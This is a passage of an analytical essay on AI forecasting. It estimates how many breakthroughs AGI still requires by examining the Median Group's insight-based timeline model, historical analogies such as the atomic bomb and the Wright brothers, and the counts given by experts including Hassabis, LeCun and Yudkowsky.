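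Evolution is a counterexample to the idea that the discoveries must be made again. In the same debate in which he estimated ten insights, Yudkowsky pointed out that a "single, simple algorithm" had designed the brain, very slowly and without understanding anything. Training a neural network is also a search for machinery that works, and it is far faster. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems, so AI may not need every part of it.

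The exercise therefore tends to count the insights needed to explain a mind. Building one may take fewer.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against copying the mind's parts in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in what people know about the task. This helped at first but later held progress back, and general methods that used more computing power eventually outperformed this approach. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover them.

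If Sutton is right, ten abilities could require anywhere from one to ten discoveries, depending on how many of the abilities a single general method can learn. An earlier essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the human brain as a general learner and describes simple designs combined with general learning as "perhaps the only viable path" to AGI. On that view, studying the mind should still lead to a small count of breakthroughs.

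Sutton's argument doesn't bring the count to zero, however, because general methods such as backpropagation and the transformer are also insights that somebody had to think of. His examples show that researchers often looked for ideas in the wrong place, but not that they now have enough of them.

Defenders of cognitive science can reply that psychologists had already named the abilities AI still lacks. Continual learning is largely a matter of long-term memory storage, and vision is still a weak point. This is true, but it is a weak prediction, because a list that covers the whole mind will include whatever AI turns out to lack. Psychologists have been more useful in distinguishing abilities that engineers might confuse. A model that can take in more text at once has a better working memory, and one that can search its notes is better at retrieval, but neither has learned the way a person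 does over a year in a job.

Storage is also the best candidate for a missing idea in Hendrycks's table. Its score stayed at zero while seven other abilities improved, which suggests that it needed something other than what was improving them. Retrieval and speed didn't improve either, but they started above zero. Read this way, the table suggests that the number of missing ideas is closer to one than to ten. That number could be too low, because Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so current scores might not reveal a missing insight in one of those areas.

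## Counting the advances already made

Lists of gaps and studies of the mind both start from what AI lacks, whereas the Median Group started from what researchers had already found. If researchers have found 60 insights in 60 years and AGI needs 80, then at that rate AGI is about 20 years away. Past insights can be roughly counted from the historical record, but the total AGI needs cannot, and the forecast depends mostly on that total.

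### The list and the straight line

In 2018 the Median Group published a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a post that proposes similar lists for other fields, the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. It presumably starts there because Chinese mathematicians of the time wrote down a method for solving simultaneous equations. The group also built an interactive model based on the list. Users guessed what percentage of the necessary discoveries people had already made, and the model calculated how long the rest would take.

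A revised version followed. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's explanation that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights, or "fundamental advances in our understanding". The group wanted to separate the effects of better understanding from those of more computing power. It argued that allocating the available power more precisely would not be enough to keep AI advancing unless computing itself improved dramatically. The model therefore assumes that scaling will not suffice.

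Epoch AI described the Median Group's model in a review of published forecasts, using figures from late 2022. The group counted only discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, which dates from 1997. It plotted their running total and fitted a straight line to the data since 1945, which assumes a constant rate of discovery. Users could enter their own probabilities for how far along the field was, or choose a ready-made formula called a Pareto distribution.

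Every discovery that passes the threshold counts the same. The transformer and the LSTM each count once, although the transformer is far more efficient at large scale. *More Insight Timelines* suggests adding judgements of relative importance to such a list, which would help, though those judgements would be as debatable as the threshold.

### From a guess to a date

The simplest version of the calculation takes one guess. Suppose that all the known insights arrived at a steady rate over the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, and that they make up a fraction f of the total AGI needs. The remaining insights will then take

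73 × (1/f − 1) years

Someone who thought in 2018 that researchers had found half of the insights needed for AGI would have expected the rest to take another 73 years, until 2091. A guess of 10% gives 2675, 80% gives 2036, and 90% gives 2026. Nobody can tell from a list of past discoveries whether the right figure is 80% or 90%, or even rule out 10%.

A probability distribution is a more honest way to enter such a guess. The Pareto distribution is named after an economist who used it to describe wealth, where most people have little and a few have enormous fortunes. Applied to insights, it allows for a total not much larger than the number already known but also for one that is hundreds of times larger. If researchers know n insights and AGI needs N, the chance that N is greater than some larger number m is

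P(N > m) = (n/m)^a, for m ≥ n

The exponent a controls how quickly the chance falls as m rises. With a = 1, there is a 50% chance that AGI needs more than twice as many insights as researchers already have, and a 25% chance that it needs more than four times as many. With a = 0.22, those chances are 86% and 74%.

Having m insights is enough if N is no larger than m, so the chance that m suffice is 1 − (n/m)^a. To turn this into dates, let r be the number of insights found per year. By 2018 researchers had n = 73r of them, and by a later year t they will have m = r × (t − 1945). When the formula divides n by m, r cancels:

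P(AGI by year t) = 1 − (73 / (t − 1945))^a

The forecast depends only on the 73 years the history covers and on the exponent, which doesn't come from the history. A list of 50 insights and a list of 500 therefore give the same forecast if both are spread evenly over the same years.

Epoch AI's summary of the model's output is for transformative or general AI. The table compares it with the formula at two values of a:

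| | a = 1 | a = 0.22 | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Chance by 2050 | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 53% | 15% | 15% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2026 | 2063 | 2060 |
| Year the chance reaches 50% | 2091 | about 3650 | after 3000 |

The exponent of 0.22 is a reconstruction, chosen because it gives results close to Epoch AI's figures. The Median Group may have used a different value. Epoch AI interpolated some of the figures in its review, so an exact match would be a coincidence. If much of the list predates 1945, the exponent would have to be somewhat higher to give the same results.

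### What a median after the year 3000 assumes

An exponent of 0.22 is a very pessimistic guess about how far along the field is. It implies an even chance that researchers in 2018 had less than about 4% of the insights AGI needs, and a 36% chance that they had less than 1%. If the list had 100 entries, there would be a 36% chance that the total was over 10,000. Yudkowsky, who used a different unit, ruled out needing even a thousand more.

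Epoch AI says that the very late dates in models of this type probably correspond to futures in which AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs. "Several" understates the number needed to delay AGI until the year 3650. At a steady rate, researchers would find several insights within a few years or decades. A date of 3650 would require them to be missing about 22 times as many as they had found since 1945.

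Oddly, the formula also moves the estimated date of AGI further away as researchers make progress without reaching it. Suppose they kept finding insights at the same rate from 2018 to 2026 but still hadn't reached AGI. Someone who redid the calculation in 2026 would replace 73 years with 81, and the median date would move from about 3650 to about 3836. Each new insight that doesn't complete AGI raises the median estimate of how many are still missing by about 22.

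This calculation would be reasonable if we knew only how many discoveries had already been made without reaching AGI, since each additional one would suggest that the total needed is larger. But AI researchers can also check what each insight enabled AI to do and which gaps closed afterwards. The transformer and the move to reasoning models closed several gaps that people had listed as serious, yet in this calculation they count only as two more discoveries that weren't enough.

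The extreme dates come mostly from the possibility of enormous totals. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economics paper that also models AI as needing an uncertain number of breakthroughs, sets a maximum on that number. Limiting the total in the Pareto formula to ten times the number of insights researchers had in 2018, with nothing else changed, raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 8% to 19% and moves the median date from about 3650 to about 2145. Setting the maximum at ten times is as hard to defend as setting none.

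The formula also gives no chance that the insights known in 2018 were already sufficient, because it spreads all of its probability over larger totals. The optimists in Cremer's interviews thought this was a real possibility. A forecaster who gave it a 30% chance, and expected enough computing power by 2050, would raise the chance of AGI by then from 8% to 35%. The Median Group's assumption that scaling isn't enough therefore affects the forecast more than anything on the group's list.

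### Epoch AI's low rating

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each of five forecasting models was to be essentially accurate in its assumptions and method, then scaled each person's answers to add up to one. The insight-based model averaged 0.03, while Cotra's model, which is based on the computing power needed to train something like a brain, averaged 0.50. Two of the eight gave the insight-based model zero, four gave it 0.01 or 0.02, one gave it 0.07, and one gave it 0.15, more than half of the total weight it received.

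Epoch AI warned readers not to take these weights literally as probabilities, but they do show that the model had little influence. Removing it would change the group's combined forecast for 2050 by less than one percentage point.

The same people gave an average of 0.28 to the method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), which is based on the number of years AI research has gone on without success. Their low rating of the insight-based model therefore wasn't simply a rejection of forecasting from broad historical patterns. With a = 1, the two methods are mathematically very close. The insight-based model also uses a list of discoveries, but if these accumulated at a steady rate, the list adds little information beyond the number of years elapsed.

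### Who draws up the list

Although the length of the list cancels out, the dates of its insights affect the forecast. If 40 of the 100 insights on a list date from before 1945, the remaining 60 arrived over 73 years, or 0.82 a year. At that rate, the full list represents about 122 years of work instead of 73. With a = 1, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 30% to 21%. Whoever compiles the list can therefore lower the estimated chance by including more ancient mathematics, even though everyone agrees on what researchers have discovered since 1945.

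It is unclear how much of the earlier work belongs on the line. Modern AI depends on the ability to solve simultaneous equations, but the line has to cover the same kind of discovery throughout, and people trying to build thinking machines after 1945 found ideas at a different rate from people measuring land.

Other compilers have made very different choices. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, last updated in April 2026, has 529 entries, from ancient automata to milestones that haven't happened yet. It lists events, so it can include a famous demonstration that relied on no new idea. It also flags entries whose verified year differs from the one first recorded. An error of a year or two hardly matters for a seven-decade trend, but it can matter a great deal whether an idea is dated by its first publication or its first successful use, as it does for backpropagation.

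Recent advances are the hardest to count. Researchers had only a year to judge an idea published in 2017 before the Median Group drew up its first list, but six decades to judge one from 1957. If compilers miss some recent ideas, discovery will seem slower than it is. Even if insights were arriving faster and faster, a plot of the cumulative count could be a straight line instead of curving upwards, because the ideas nobody had recognised yet would be concentrated in the most recent years.

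### The straight line and the crowd of researchers

A constant arrival rate is surprising because the number of people looking for insights has grown quickly. AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence relevant to AI forecasts, found that attendance at large AI conferences grew by an average of 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, enough to nearly quadruple it. If the number of insights found each year had grown as fast, the running total would have curved steeply upwards.

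Yet steady output from rapidly growing effort is common in other fields. Bloom and colleagues, cited in an OECD book on research productivity, found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a constant pace for half a century while the research effort behind each doubling grew nearly twentyfold. This is probably because people find the easier ideas first. So a straight line is a reasonable starting assumption, but insights might arrive more slowly if the number of AI researchers levelled off.

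In the same book, a contributor named Kressel objects that shrinking transistors is only one way to improve a chip, and that engineers have also made chips more energy-efficient. Counting only one type of advance can therefore make a field look stuck while it progresses in other ways. This may also happen in AI, since a list of LSTM-sized insights leaves out most of the improvements in training data that Patel and Han measured.

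AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which may be a better reason to expect the rate to rise. If insights arrived ten times as fast from 2026 onwards, the chance of AGI by 2050 would rise from 23% to 75% with a = 1, and from 6% to 26% with a = 0.22. Even with the speed-up, an exponent of 0.22 gives only a slightly higher chance than an exponent of 1 without it.

### A use for the model

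To its credit, the Median Group stated its assumptions openly, so anyone who disagrees with the insight-based model's forecast can find the assumption responsible and change it, as in the calculations above. Many people give a date for AGI and mention that a few ideas are missing, but don't say how many or how quickly they expect them, so nobody can check the reasoning behind the date.

A reader commenting on the announcement of the revised version argued roughly that building a clear, evidence-based model of something important is among the most valuable work a person can do at the margin. The commenter admitted to not having looked at this model in detail.

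The evidence is the weaker part of that defence because it has so little effect on the forecast. The figure of 8% by 2050 comes mainly from a guess about the share of insights still missing, though a reader could easily mistake it for the product of historical research.

The formula is more useful for working backwards from a forecast date to the share of insights already found. Someone who accepts the straight line and gives even odds of AGI by 2040 must also think there is an even chance that researchers already have at least 85% of the insights AGI needs, because 2026 is 81 years after 1945 and 2040 is 95 years after it (81 ÷ 95). Anyone who finds that figure too high would need a later date or a reason to expect insights to arrive faster. The calculation turns a vague disagreement about dates into a definite one about how much is missing, though it doesn't establish the actual share.

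### The ideas behind the atomic bomb

Technologies that people have finished inventing would be a better basis for the prior, because the number of ideas each one needed is known. One can list those ideas, pick a date before the technology worked, and see how many were still missing and whether anyone knew at the time.

The atomic bomb is a good test because its history is unusually well documented. By September 1933, physicists had at least six of the ideas it needed: radioactivity (1896), the equivalence of mass and energy (1905), the atomic nucleus (1911), isotopes (1913), the artificial conversion of one element into another (1919) and the neutron (1932). That month, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

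A uranium bomb still required five more ideas. Leo Szilard had the first almost at once, reportedly after reading about Rutherford's speech. He realized that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and the reaction would grow until it released a huge amount of energy. Szilard didn't know which element would do this and spent years looking for one. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain his secret patent. Within days of that letter, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had evidence that neutrons split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out what had happened.

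The remaining ideas came quickly. In early 1939 Niels Bohr realised that slow neutrons were mainly splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, and teams in Paris and New York found that each split released extra neutrons. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small lump of pure uranium-235 would explode. Their estimate of about a pound was far too low, but the true amount was still small enough for an aeroplane to carry.

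Someone in September 1933 who knew that exactly five ideas were missing could have applied the Median Group's method. Physicists had found six ideas in about 37 years, so at the same rate five more would take 31 years, until the mid-1960s. They actually took six and a half years, until March 1940. Someone who didn't know the number could have used the Pareto formula, which would have given a 15% chance of having all the ideas by that date with a = 1, and about 3% with a = 0.22.

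One case can't refute a probability of 15%, or even 3%. Another historian might choose different ideas, perhaps leaving out the equivalence of mass and energy because nobody had to use it to set off the explosion. But a different list would probably still show the pace increasing. The last five ideas came almost five times as fast as the first six, because physicists learned from each discovery what to look for next, and by 1939 many of them were looking. A straight line can't represent this acceleration.

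Physicists could count the missing ideas only once very few were left. In 1933, the leading expert thought the goal was hopeless, and the person who disagreed spent five years on the wrong elements. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and when the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken apart, hardly anyone took notice. After the discovery of fission, physicists could name the main open questions within weeks and design experiments to answer them.

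After all the ideas were in place, building a bomb took another five years and an enormous industrial effort, and the Median Group's calculation leaves out this stage. For AI, the equivalent delay would be the time needed to build large enough computers, which took decades in the case of backpropagation.

### One missing idea and fifty years

The Wright brothers' case is different because Wilbur Wright counted the unsolved problems beforehand. In September 1901, he told engineers in Chicago that flying machines faced three kinds of difficulty: wings, power, and balance and steering. He considered only balance and steering still unsolved, and said that the age of flying machines would have arrived once somebody worked it out. A few weeks earlier, by his own later account, he had told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.

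The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, a little over two years later. Wilbur's count of one was slightly too low. Their wings had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so the brothers had to build a wind tunnel and collect their own data. They also had to add a movable rudder to keep the glider from spinning out of a turn, and work out that a propeller should be designed as a rotating wing. That makes about three ideas, depending on how one divides them. Although his count was close, Wilbur overestimated the time by a factor of more than twenty. Even a nearly correct count is of little use for predicting a date if the forecaster has no idea how quickly the missing insights will come.

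A technology's performance doesn't reliably reflect the number of ideas behind it. The Hiroshima bomb was as powerful as more than 3,000 times its weight in TNT, far beyond anything chemists had achieved with explosives. Particle accelerators also depended on several new principles, including ways to keep particles in step as they sped up and to collide two beams head-on. Yet AI Impacts found no jump in accelerator energies that exceeded ten years of progress at earlier rates. A smooth trend in AI performance is therefore weak evidence that no large ideas are needed to continue it.

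People remember the bomb and the aeroplane partly because success came so soon after experts had doubted it, so the two are not a random sample. Experts can also be too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a method for controlled fusion within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion power station was selling electricity. A prior based only on finished technologies would leave out fusion, since nobody can yet say how many ideas it needs, and would make the last few insights look easier to find than they often are.

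## Experts who name a number

Most people who say how many breakthroughs are missing have worked on AI or argued about it for years, and they give the number that seems right to them without calculating it.

Sarma and colleagues organise the disagreement about AGI around three questions: whether current approaches can reach it, how quickly AI's abilities will grow, and how quickly the technology will transform the economy. The number of missing breakthroughs belongs to the first. They attribute much of the disagreement to differing definitions, but add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of their review, which human researchers directed and checked.)

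### Zero

The best argument for zero, which Kokotajlo also cites, is AI's record of overcoming supposed limits. People who answer zero see no reason why the next limit should be different. Even some who expect a breakthrough accept part of the argument. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "you can wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data".

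A test result from September 2026 shows how a gap can close without a new idea. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People solve essentially all of them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that AI lacked an important idea about learning in new situations.

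But researchers overcame some of the earlier limits with new ideas. In 2016, a year before the transformer, a forecaster could have pointed to the steady progress of LSTMs and said that no breakthrough was necessary. Researchers later overcame several more limits with reasoning models. The record is good evidence that limits are overcome, often quickly, but much weaker evidence that this happens without new insights.

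The count is also zero if AGI already exists. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, and Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

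Altman's position is less clear. He once said AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told *TIME* that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year. Yet Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a few days before the launch he reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

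Infobae also reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. This figure can't be the share of insights already found. If researchers had found 80% of them in the 81 years since 1945, the Median Group's linear extrapolation would put the rest another 20 years away, whereas OpenAI was talking about months.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most paid work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that asks a model to automate workflows with several steps. Without human scores on the same tests, these figures can't establish whether Astra meets the definition, but they hardly suggest that it clearly does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, declined to call it AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims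 we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation's president described Astra as meaningful progress and repeated an earlier warning that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The foundation's reason is that its puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

Brockman's count of zero breakthroughs depends mainly on a generous definition of AGI. If AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, today's AI still lacks continual learning, and the launch of Astra did not show whether achieving it requires a new idea.

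### One or two

Just before guessing "zero to two" in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says, "Nobody knows how to calculate when that will happen." He describes modern AI systems as huge arrays of numbers that engineers nudge towards better performance until they start working, for reasons nobody understands. If AI advances this way, the count can be low even though intelligence is poorly understood, because engineers don't have to understand a mind to produce one. This may be why the guess is so much lower than the ten insights he estimated in 2011, although the two guesses also use different units, the transformer now and Pearl's networks then.

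His range includes both zero and one, and the difference affects how suddenly AGI might arrive. If nothing is missing, AI should approach AGI gradually as developers scale it up. If one idea is missing, whoever finds it can add it to models that already know far more than any person and work much faster, so the last step might be sudden. Even then, it would probably take months, because the first version of a new method usually works poorly and has to be improved.

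Hassabis gave the most detailed version of the low count in January 2026. He told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and mentioned continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Hassabis wanted models to store only the important parts, as he said the brain does. He allowed that scaling might be enough, and favored the view that more breakthroughs are needed only "if you were to push me".

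Hassabis didn't say how he grouped the four gaps into one or two breakthroughs, but some of them must share a solution or need no breakthrough. Continual learning, memory and context windows plausibly share a solution, because all three involve deciding what to keep from experience. Planning would then either need the second breakthrough or be a gap that further training can close.

Hassabis also suggested that part of the solution exists. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned games from scratch, and a related program could keep building on what it had already learned. He wanted to combine such methods with large language models, so that a model would change as people used it. He warned that games are much easier than the real world and that nobody had yet made the combination work.

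His definition of AGI makes "one or two" look low. He requires an AI to have all the human brain's cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as the physical skills of elite athletes. In the same interview, he said current systems were "nowhere near" that level of invention and a long way off in robotics, but he included neither among the gaps he linked to the one or two breakthroughs. He may expect both to follow once AI can learn and plan better, but if they don't, AGI by his definition needs more than two breakthroughs.

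### The same list with a different date

Hassabis has given interviewers many dates for AGI and many lists of what is still missing, so one can check whether the lists shrank as the date came closer. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away. By June, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at perhaps 50%. Asked whether AI first needed a big breakthrough, he said it did, but that one was in the works.

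In January 2026 he again said AGI was five to ten years away. At a summit in New Delhi the following month, he said five to eight (Observer, 2026). By April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it was two to three years away, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

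| When he spoke | Implied date of AGI | What he said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2028–2030 | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses |
| June 2025 | 2030–2035 (50% chance) | A big breakthrough |
| January 2026 | 2031–2036 | Continual learning, memory, efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning |
| February 2026 | 2031–2034 | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency, creativity |
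| April 2026 | By 2031 | Continual learning, long-term planning, memory, consistency |
| October 2026 | 2028–2029 | No list reported, but he proposed a test of scientific invention |

His list of problems didn't shrink, and he repeatedly named planning, consistency and some form of lasting memory or learning. In another April interview he still included reasoning, although AI had improved enormously at it. The number of breakthroughs he expected may even have risen, since The Decoder summarised him that month as expecting "several major advances", though this could be the reporter's wording.

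The test Demis Hassabis proposed in October would require an AI to make a major physics discovery by itself, which suggests that invention was still missing too. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes training an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives the years as 1901 and 1905.

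The forecast date moved more than four years further away after January 2025, then came back. The October 2026 forecast centres on spring 2029, within a few months of where the January 2025 forecast centred. Hassabis said in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which is a fair description of 2026 but not of the two years together.

Progress on AI agents could explain the change in 2026, and Tom's Guide gives it as one reason for his growing confidence. An AI that can carry out long tasks has partly closed the planning gap, even if planning stays on the list. A change in definition may also have contributed, because the one that came with his latest date in the table included physical skill. But that can't be the whole explanation, because he gave a similar range in June 2025 while speaking only of cognitive abilities.

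Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the January range with a statement from late spring that AGI would come around 2030, "plus or minus a year". He sided with the January range and said AGI wouldn't arrive this decade. He reasonably objected to how quickly the forecast had moved, but a forecaster who never changes a date despite new evidence is no more reliable. Hassabis's dates have also mostly stayed within a few years of 2030. In 2010, Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, and DeepMind's founders were already aiming for 2030.

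### A change of approach

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. He doesn't think language models will get them there. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes three limitations of these models.

The first is that language models learn by predicting every detail of their input. This works for text because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Scientists get around this kind of problem by ignoring details they can't predict. For example, the ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

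The second is that a language model has no proper world model, by which LeCun means one that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. With a world model, a system could search for actions that lead to a goal, even in a situation it had never faced.

His third objection is to how developers improve language models after pretraining, often with answers written by experts. The number of possible questions is infinite, so the training will always miss some unusual ones, and a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly seem stupid when asked one of them.

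His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which trains two parts together. An encoder turns the input into a simplified representation, and a predictor estimates what comes next within that representation, so the system doesn't have to predict every pixel. The difficulty is that the encoder can make prediction trivial by giving the same output for every input. LeCun would also stack several levels, with the higher ones discarding more detail and predicting further ahead.

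He doesn't give a number in that conversation, but his count may be low even though he rejects language models. If he is right about JEPA, the most important idea already exists, and making it work at scale and in several layers might take only one or two more insights.

The evidence since then is mixed. Visual perception is still a weak point for AI, which fits LeCun's first objection. His objection about planning looks weaker now that agents plan and carry out long software jobs. He could reply that these agents are no longer pure language models, and he acknowledges that some systems search by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to choose the best. That makes the disagreement narrower than it sounds. Hassabis, who rejects the idea that language models are a dead end, told Kantrowitz that the only open question was whether large models like today's would be the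 sole component of AGI or one of several.

LeCun admits he has misjudged this kind of question before. He had spent at least ten years trying to train systems by having them predict video, and was surprised when such a simple method worked so well for text.

Francesca Rossi, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes a different addition. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that neural networks should work alongside explicit rules and logic. For instance, a language model might suggest an answer and a rule-based program would check that it made sense. This amounts to one missing ingredient, but it already exists in part, because mathematicians use proof-checking software on what AI systems write. As part of her evidence, she said models that could solve Olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic, which is much less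 true now.

### Declining to give a number

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, sees a fair number of obstacles between current AI and AGI but doesn't give a count. He thinks researchers could be very close, needing only one insight to tie existing ideas together, or they could need a long series of difficult ideas, each of which depends on the one before. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years at 3% to 10%, and he has since suggested around 20% by 2045.

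He thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to form new concepts. People constantly rework their ideas as they learn, while language models, in his view, mostly use concepts that were already in their training data. He also thinks AI's successes are easy to misread, because developers train it on short tasks with answers that are easy to check, and those are the tasks people find most impressive. He compares this to search engines, which can produce a superb poem after a few keystrokes. Anyone who forgot that a person had written the poem would think computers had made an enormous leap.

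People who disagree with him have asked him to name something AI won't be able to do soon. He finds the request frustrating, because an AI might pass any particular test without the understanding the test was meant to detect. But he has said he would be much more worried by a model that produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often.

AI's recent mathematical proofs don't clearly meet that standard. A proof can be extraordinary and still rely on concepts mathematicians already had, and Benson-Tilsen has said he can't tell in advance how much of a given problem requires new ones. That is fair, but it makes his view hard to test. If AI can prove famous conjectures without changing the estimate of what is missing, it is unclear how anyone would notice progress on it.

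Another objection is practical: most jobs, including much of research, use concepts that somebody else invented. If AI can use those concepts well enough to do most AI research, it may not need to invent new ones as people do until quite late, or it may find a clumsy substitute. Benson-Tilsen answers that speeding up part of the work has a limited effect. If a task takes half of a project's time and AI makes it almost instant, the project goes about twice as fast, and further improvement in that task won't help. If the other half is coming up with really new ideas, AI's progress elsewhere won't bring them much closer.

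### What 475 researchers said about scaling

The best-known survey on this subject accompanied a report by a panel of 24 researchers, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Two-thirds of respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), and 53% were in North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

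If these answers are representative, most AI researchers thought in early 2025 that the count was probably not zero, but the answers don't show whether it was one or fifty. Someone who thinks scaling probably won't be enough might still expect known techniques to fill the gap, as Aguirre did for most of the abilities in his table.

The phrase "current approaches" could mean several things. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the question as one about adding more computing power and data to current models. That is narrower than the survey's phrase, which could also cover training by trial and reward. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time. A respondent who didn't think of them as a current approach could have answered "unlikely" and been right even if reasoning models led to AGI without any further breakthrough.

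The number of academics in the sample may have affected the result, but it can't explain all of it. Even if every academic had answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", they would have accounted for only 67 of the 76 percentage points. At least nine points must have come from the remaining third of respondents, which means more than a quarter of them agreed. It may matter more that many respondents weren't trying to build AGI, since 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

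The panel's list of what AI lacked was much like Hassabis's. It included long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory for past events, along with causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. So people who run AI companies and academics who doubt them can agree on most of the gaps but disagree about how hard they will be to close.

No major survey of AI researchers seems to have asked how many breakthroughs are missing. A useful survey would define AGI and how large an advance counts as a breakthrough, then ask for the probability that the number is zero, one, two and so on. That would separate people who are fairly sure the number is one from people who say "one or two" because they have no idea. The questions would need careful wording, because Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in a different way can change researchers' estimated dates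 by 10 to 15 years.

### How far to trust expert judgement

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, going back to 1950, is a good reason for caution. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. DeepMind's 20-year forecast from 2010 falls in the middle of that range. It could still be right, but a forecaster might have said the same in any decade.

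They also looked at what psychologists know about expert judgement, which tends to be good when experts get quick feedback and can divide a problem into parts. Forecasters have had no feedback on AGI itself, because it hasn't arrived, but they can divide the problem into parts, for example by counting the missing insights. By that standard, Hassabis's list is more useful than his date, since other people can check whether AI has acquired each ability.

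In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell identifies some of the errors behind past optimism about AI. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She likens this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, a comparison that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother. Another error is to assume that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. She also warns that researchers who call a program's behaviour "learning" or "understanding" may come to believe that it does what those words mean for people.

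All of these errors lead people to undercount the missing ideas. The first is a weaker objection than it was in 2021, because a single model can now write software, prove theorems and fill in tax forms. The second still applies, because AI has trouble with pictures that people find easy. The third applies to the counts themselves, because a word such as "memory" on a list of gaps can refer to several abilities, not all of which need a new idea.

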